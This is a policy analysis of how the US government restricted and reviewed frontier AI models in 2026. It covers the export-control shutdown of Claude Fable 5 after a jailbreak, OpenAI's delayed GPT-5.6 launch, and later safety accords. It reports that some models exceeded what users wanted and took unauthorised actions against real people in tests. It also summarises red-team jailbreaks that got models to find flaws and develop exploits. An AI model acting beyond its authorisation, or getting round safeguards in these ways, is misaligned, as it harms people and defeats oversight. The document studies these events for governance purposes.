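Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Many people also reached the model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned those companies that a request sent automatically on behalf of a foreign employee might count as an export too. Anthropic might have built a system to admit only Americans if it had had weeks to prepare, but it had only hours and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, so it had little choice but to shut everyone out.

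The main legal difficulty is that someone who uses a model remotely receives only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had concluded in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

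One possible argument for the government was that a foreign company could put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this practice, called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed-export rule exempts the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. That would support an order against such answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop them, and whether they could was the point in dispute.

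Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan it was "on very shaky legal ground". The legal case seems strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff who could handle the model's weights, and weakest for ordinary users in allied countries. The provision on military intelligence targets a short list of states, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world.

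### The evidence about the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest statement of the government's case in a post on X, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards, so if the safeguards failed, people who should not have Mythos's abilities would get them. He said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and pointed out that Anthropic had spent months telling the world how dangerous Mythos was. A White House official told Politico that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had proof.

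Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) with tests of other models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as a precaution.

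Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 security specialists wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Most of the signatories had presumably not seen the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

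Anthropic's tests are good evidence against the claim that Amazon's researchers got something dangerous out of Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere. The tests do not show what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique on harder targets, where the underlying model is much better than its rivals. Anthropic says the technique did not expose those abilities, but outsiders cannot check this because neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment is public. Officials, who had a day to decide, had reason to worry that a small breach might lead to a larger one.

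The way the dispute ended, however, suggests that the problem was modest. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests, and the government let Fable 5 return. If officials had thought the safeguards were weak in general, one new filter should not have satisfied them.

The two sides also disagree about what happened between them:

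| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| Warning | Officials spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate | The company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
| Response to the jailbreak | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the problem |
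| Chinese access | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos | Officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak |

Most of these claims come from unnamed sources. The suspicion about China is especially hard to assess because Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, could not establish which group was involved, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out.

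### Notice, reasons and appeal

About four and a half hours passed between the first phone call and the letter. Nobody has reported an attack in progress, which might have required the government to move that fast. Officials could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the problem, or ordered it to tighten its cybersecurity filters in the meantime. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies of this kind, so officials use blunt ones.

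Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The public learned the government's reasons from anonymous officials and Sacks, and could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The Commerce Department publishes explanations of many of its export restrictions. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objects that because the department negotiated this one in private, the next company has no clear guidance on what would get its model withdrawn.

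On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that Congress requires before the department identifies an emerging technology to control.

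Anthropic could apply for licences, but only to the department that had issued the order. Going to court would have been slow. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the general statute that lets judges review agency actions, so a challenger would have had to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The Next Web (2026) reports that one customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that the company dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic had good reason to negotiate instead of suing, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open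 hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. No court therefore ruled on whether the government has the power to have a released model withdrawn, and the government can claim that power again.

The Atlantic Council proposes that officials should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. A written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to contest, and officials might have been more careful if they had known they would have to defend it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 18 days. Several bills in Congress would write into law a power to block models.

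Anthropic did not object to government intervention in principle. Days before the June order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The order met almost none of his conditions. The government held Anthropic to account for releasing the model without giving anyone outside the executive branch a practical way to challenge the government over the order.

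### What Anthropic promised

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as grounds for lifting the controls. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

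Anthropic set out its own version in more detail:

- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let officials test its fixes, and show them its reports on threats before publication.
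- It will create teams to work on the government's research priorities in AI security and supply computing power for testing.
- It will help to develop a shared, voluntary standard of security and evaluation for all frontier developers.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait for permission before releasing a model. But after losing its best product in one evening, Anthropic is unlikely to launch another over officials' objections. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing members, including foreign ones, could regain access.

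Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Officials had no agreed scale in June, and having one might have made the argument calmer. But the companies writing the scale could make it lenient, so the government would need to test jailbreaks itself before relying on the companies' scores.

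### The charge of political motive

The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic for months. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it is challenging in court. Sacks had called the company "woke". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

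Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The argument for lawfare is that the government put no similar controls on other models, although Anthropic had found that some could do what alarmed Amazon.

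Sacks and the White House denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so it did not treat only a company it disliked this way. The warning also came from one of Anthropic's investors.

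There is better evidence that personal trust affected the decision. An administration official told Axios, "They screwed us" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told the same reporters that if nobody could make the model jailbreak-proof, the solution might be a change of attitude. A government may reasonably consider whether a company takes warnings seriously. But if it publishes no criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a company handled risks badly or only dealt badly with officials.

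### A shutdown within hours

Less than five hours after the letter arrived, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Axios concluded that the United States was now able and willing to stop a frontier model from spreading. No fine or lawsuit in the earlier cases worked nearly as quickly. If a model were helping people attack power grids, acting this quickly could save lives, and a government that had to wait for a court or a new law might act too late.

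The order worked because Anthropic is an American company, kept the weights on its own machines and obeyed. A similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model, and a Chinese developer could have ignored it. The order also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders at international partners. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Several European politicians took the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American models.

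*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. A government can move quickly and still keep some accountability if it has to justify itself within days of acting.

### Toner's case for regular assessments

After this shutdown, Helen Toner told Axios she would rather have someone assess each company's strongest models every quarter or so than rely on pre-launch checks, which companies might rush. Her approach would also cover unreleased models. The June order did little about the risks of internal use, since Anthropic's American staff could keep using both models.

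Regular assessments would probably have improved the decision in June. Assessors would already have known what Fable 5's underlying model and its main competitors could do, with and without safeguards. Officials could have compared Amazon's findings with the assessors' results on the first afternoon, instead of leaving Anthropic to run the comparison and publish it after the shutdown.

Quarterly assessments might still have missed the jailbreak. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards within two days. A company could also finish and release a model between assessments, or change its safeguards just before a launch. Toner's approach therefore seems better suited to measuring what models can do than to checking the safeguards on a particular product. Someone still has to test those safeguards near the time of release and afterwards.

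Toner also wants outside audits, legal liability and a technically capable government agency. CAISI is the obvious candidate to be that agency, but the Atlantic Council wrote in July that CAISI was underfunded and had no confirmed director and no authority to restrict a model.

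## GPT-5.6 and federal review before release

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was still offline, the US government asked OpenAI to delay the public release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Officials issued no order this time, but OpenAI agreed. A small group of vetted customers got the model first, and the public got it 13 days later. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

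### CAISI's testing agreements

By then, the federal government had been testing unreleased models for almost two years. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI by the Trump administration), which is part of the federal standards agency NIST. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

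Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. CAISI tests models for abilities that matter to national security. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it keeps refusing their requests. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

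By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The figure seems to include tests both before and after release, and NIST did not list the models or the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public information about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. CAISI also cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. NIST describes the results of CAISI's work as "voluntary product improvements", so a company could release a model without acting on the findings.

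### Trump's order of 2 June 2026

On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results. After Mythos Preview, his officials designed a new review process, which some publicly compared to an "FDA for AI". Trump was due to sign an executive order for it in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

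On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409. The May draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order gives it 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

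The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how capable models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
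3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a company that followed every step could wait well over a month before a public launch.

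He also specified that the review section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause stops officials from basing a licensing system on that part of the order, but agencies keep every power they have under other laws, including export control. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that thought officials had turned the review into licensing could not sue under this clause.

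The threshold concerns only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that might escape its developer's control, would fall outside the review unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds that Trump provided no new money, and that the review could miss dangers if major developers did not take part or the time allowed was too short.

Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the voluntary part a "fiction". Thierer's view soon looked like the more accurate description of how officials would treat companies.

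### From the request to the launch

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do since before the order against Fable 5. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. The source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The new review they were asking OpenAI to go through did not yet exist, and officials had until 1 August to design it.

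Some officials were not satisfied even with a limited release. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Sam Altman after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials. Lutnick reportedly warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear each customer first, and that OpenAI described this as sending names and getting feedback. If OpenAI would drop any name that officials objected to, the government's feedback had the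 same effect as clearance.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought cooperation offered the best chance of a wider release within weeks. But it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

CAISI ran the tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and that night OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

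The White House's account, in which officials made no decision, is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's warning. It also contradicts OpenAI, which said it had received a green light from US government leadership, as Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* The difference matters for accountability because people can ask officials to explain a decision only if they made one.

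### What changed in GPT-5.6

Altman told CNBC that officials had tested the model and flagged concerns, and that OpenAI "made many changes through the process", according to The Star's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'* (2026). He did not say what the changes were. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the model itself, and that the company did not respond to a request for more information.

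The best public evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) from 26 June with its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from launch day. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and the figures for the model's own answers are for the largest, Sol.

| | Preview card, 26 June | Launch card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk rating | High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk | Same |
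| Safe answers to the most severe biology requests, without the filters | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Dangerous biology test cases that the monitoring system caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Dangerous cyber test cases that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| How much the cyber safeguards block | No comparison in the summary | About ten times as much potentially harmful activity as with previous models |
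| Outside attempts to jailbreak the safeguards | General description | Results from four private organisations and Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Access to the most sensitive cyber abilities | Users must verify their identity | Individuals must also secure their accounts, and OpenAI is further restricting high-risk entities and jurisdictions |

The identical biology scores suggest that OpenAI did not retrain the model, although it may have reused its earlier results. The changes it describes are to the safeguards around the model and to who can get past them. It wrote that it was taking "a more conservative approach", and it added an easy way for people to retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

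The tenfold figure compares GPT-5.6 with older models, so it does not measure what OpenAI changed during the 13 days. The monitoring system caught slightly fewer of the dangerous cyber cases at launch than in the preview, which might reflect a small adjustment to the filters or to the test. Some changes may also have been unrelated to the government, because OpenAI kept improving the safeguards in response to attacks that the four private organisations had begun on 3 June, three weeks before the preview.

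Officials had worried about Chinese access to Mythos, so one would expect them to want changes like the new restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. But OpenAI does not attribute the restrictions to the review, and the launch card's sections on cybersecurity and safeguards contain no results from CAISI. The public therefore doesn't know what CAISI found, which concerns officials raised, or which of the "many changes" addressed them. OpenAI's announcement did not name the partners either.

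The British institute's findings make this silence more troubling. In every round of testing up to the launch, the institute got past the cyber safeguards with a universal jailbreak, often after only a few hours of work. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

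On the public evidence, this was at least as serious as the jailbreak that preceded the order against Fable 5. Anthropic says that jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. Officials may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently. Sol appears to be slightly weaker than Mythos 5, and OpenAI could show that it had responded to each report. But the government has not published its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether it held both companies to the same standard.

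A review of cyber skills can also miss what a model does on its own initiative. OpenAI reported in both cards that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user wanted, though it rarely did so. In August the British institute disclosed that Sol had taken two unauthorised actions against real people or organisations during tests in July, and Mythos 5 had taken 17. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had the same setup.

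### The framework that officials did not publish

The White House said it had finished the review framework by the deadline. On 4 August officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that the White House announced no agreement.

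Journalists have pieced together some of the contents from people who were briefed:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term.
- Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is as close to ready for launch as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration then have up to 30 days to review it.
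- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Companies can keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and asked for this jointly.

The limit on employees' access is the most surprising item, because most checks on release leave a company free to use an unreleased model internally. But the limit would come late and last only as long as the review. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a developer may already have used a model internally for months by the time it is close to launch.

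Smaller developers object that a few large competitors helped shape rules that others cannot read. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework. A large developer also has security staff, government contacts and the means to give officials controlled access to a model, while a smaller one may not know when the framework applies to it.

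Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and the companies that make them disagree about whether this helps. They avoid a possible month of delay, which could let them catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they don't know whether they could submit their own models for review. The fear seems most realistic for sales to banks, hospitals and government agencies, which have to justify their choice of supplier.

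The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials, such as those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary review would probably have missed these anyway, since Chinese developers have little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. Omitting American open-weight models is more serious. Nobody can withdraw their weights after release, so reviewing them beforehand matters more than it does for closed models.

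The main defence of secrecy is that publishing detailed tests of offensive hacking would help attackers assess and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to score just below the threshold. These are good reasons to classify the tests, but not to hide which kinds of model the review covers, who conducts it, how the government selects trusted partners or what a company can do if it disagrees.

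Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework. They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The advocacy group ARI also argued that the rules should be public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants a law on frontier AI, objected to putting the review inside the national security agencies, arguing that a civilian agency would be easier to see and question.

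### The launches after GPT-5.6

It is unclear how far federal officials reviewed later models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, or whether they asked for changes. Trump's order does not require anyone to disclose that a review took place, and the threshold is classified. Federal officials may have reviewed a model even if the company doesn't mention it when announcing the model.

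When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised government testers early access, and that promise would cover Fable 5.2 if the newer model was enough of an advance. Altman said OpenAI now understood the process, so he expected it to be "much smoother" for the company's next model.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August and gave its own "critical" risk threshold as the reason. That may be the whole explanation, but a company can now also hold a model back because officials privately asked it to, and outsiders learn only the reason it chooses to give.

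### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Trump's order contains no penalty for staying out of the review. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company that declines may still find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for other companies' models. OpenAI was probably successful enough to withstand those disadvantages for a while.

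Export control was a much bigger threat. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had shown that he could shut down a model within hours, and Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone on the day of OpenAI's preview. OpenAI would have had the same difficulty as Anthropic in separating American users from foreign ones. It might have had a good case in court, because it was unclear whether remote use of a model counts as an export, but a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the delay. OpenAI waited 13 days and kept about 20 customers while it waited, whereas the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A company comparing these outcomes would cooperate even if it expected to win in court.

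OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It wrote that it chose a phased release partly because its tests could not capture every way people might use the model. Roytburg and Nolan report that it planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the public launch, so some of the delay might have happened without the request. According to Quartz, Altman was also discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI, which gave him another reason to avoid a quarrel. Those discussions may have influenced his praise for officials' "impressive" technical capabilities, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

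A second shutdown in a month would have hurt the government too. It would have disrupted many more businesses and given foreign customers another reason to look for alternatives to American models. It might also have led to the court ruling on export controls that the government avoided when Anthropic chose to negotiate. OpenAI therefore probably had some bargaining power, and may have used it to get a quick review.

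Smaller companies would have less leverage. An official who delays OpenAI without good reason can expect calls from thousands of its business customers, while a start-up might run out of money before anyone noticed the delay. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, complains that it has no consistent rules. A formal licence would be more burdensome on paper, but applicants could expect to know the criteria and to be able to appeal the decision. Altman said federal testing should be "understandable, fair and quick", and the review of GPT-5.6 was at least quick.

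## The White House accord, the planned standards body and outside evaluators

If all the leading AI developers followed the same safety rules, each would lose less ground to competitors by being cautious. The developers could also write the rules faster than Congress and with more technical knowledge. American developers tried several versions of this approach in autumn 2026. Six companies signed an accord at the White House, three of them planned a joint standards body, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These measures were voluntary, so their value depends on what happens when a company breaks a rule or an evaluator finds a problem.

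### The accord of 29 September

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whose companies also develop AI models, were at the White House that day but did not sign.

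The text takes up about one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control and audit that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how reliably it behaves, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
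2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

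The accord is broader than the federal review Trump created in June. It applies during training, so it covers models that a company never releases, and it addresses biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded two employees' warnings about monitoring. The accord's second and fourth layers address this kind of failure, as an internal team should check whether anyone acted on such a warning, and the directors should hear about it. But OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt a release, and there is no sign that the warnings reached it.

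The accord sets no deadline for putting these layers in place, names nobody to enforce them and provides no penalty for a company that ignores them. It gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. If an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the directors are supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but the company does not have to hold the model back in the meantime. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were also voluntary, but they included a promise to withhold a model that was too dangerous.

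Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to manage the government's relations with the companies. The accord gives it no power to punish a company.

A company that broke its word could still face legal action. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often used that law against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The FTC or a state attorney general could try the same with a company that falsely advertised its compliance with the accord. They would have to prove that the company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word, and that would be difficult without a definition or a deadline.

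### The arguments over self-policing

Trump relies on the companies mainly because of competition with China. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, an Axios article by Basu (2026), reports that adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Huang argued that "safety is how trust is earned", which implies that companies have a commercial reason to follow the accord voluntarily.

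Zuckerberg emphasised the checks inside each company. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors". That could be a real change at a company where one person has dominated decisions about AI. But at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, the founder's votes give him great influence over who sits on the board, so an independent director who opposed Zuckerberg or Musk over a launch might not remain a director for long.

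There is also a practical case for starting with a voluntary arrangement. Few people have audited a frontier developer, and Illinois will not require such audits until 2028, so companies that begin now could find out which methods work before a legislature makes them compulsory. The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

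The signatories disagreed so much about the danger that they probably could not have agreed on anything stricter. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Huang had described alarming predictions about AI as "irresponsible". Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

Critics think the accord mainly helps the administration avoid passing laws. Austin repeats Wired's description of it as a "pinky swear". Bill Gates had said the week before that self-regulation was not enough for AI. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press report from a San Francisco technology conference in October, describes investors and founders as delighted with the White House's approach and adds that the country was further from governing AI than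 it had been a few years before.

The history of financial auditing supports the critics. The accord's four layers resemble those that large American companies use for their accounts, and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting, had all of them. Its outside auditor was one of the world's leading firms, and a former accounting professor chaired the board's audit committee. But Enron also paid the auditor large consulting fees, and the accounting profession largely policed itself. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and making executives criminally liable if they knowingly certify false accounts. The accord includes no comparable inspection body or criminal liability.

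### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on something more substantial, a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

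The three companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead on their own. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

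*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the planned body, whose name is tentative. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The companies had not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

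If the authority works as planned, it could supply much of what the accord lacks. The accord asks each company to find an outside auditor but does not say what makes an auditor competent or independent. The authority could define this by certifying auditors, and it could also provide a permanent staff for the companies' regular meetings. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which signed the accord, are not among the three companies behind the authority. If Meta and xAI stay out, two of the largest American developers would not have to follow its standards. As of early December, the founders do not seem to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules.

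### How FINRA works

The founders are basing the standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers may advertise and what they must tell customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

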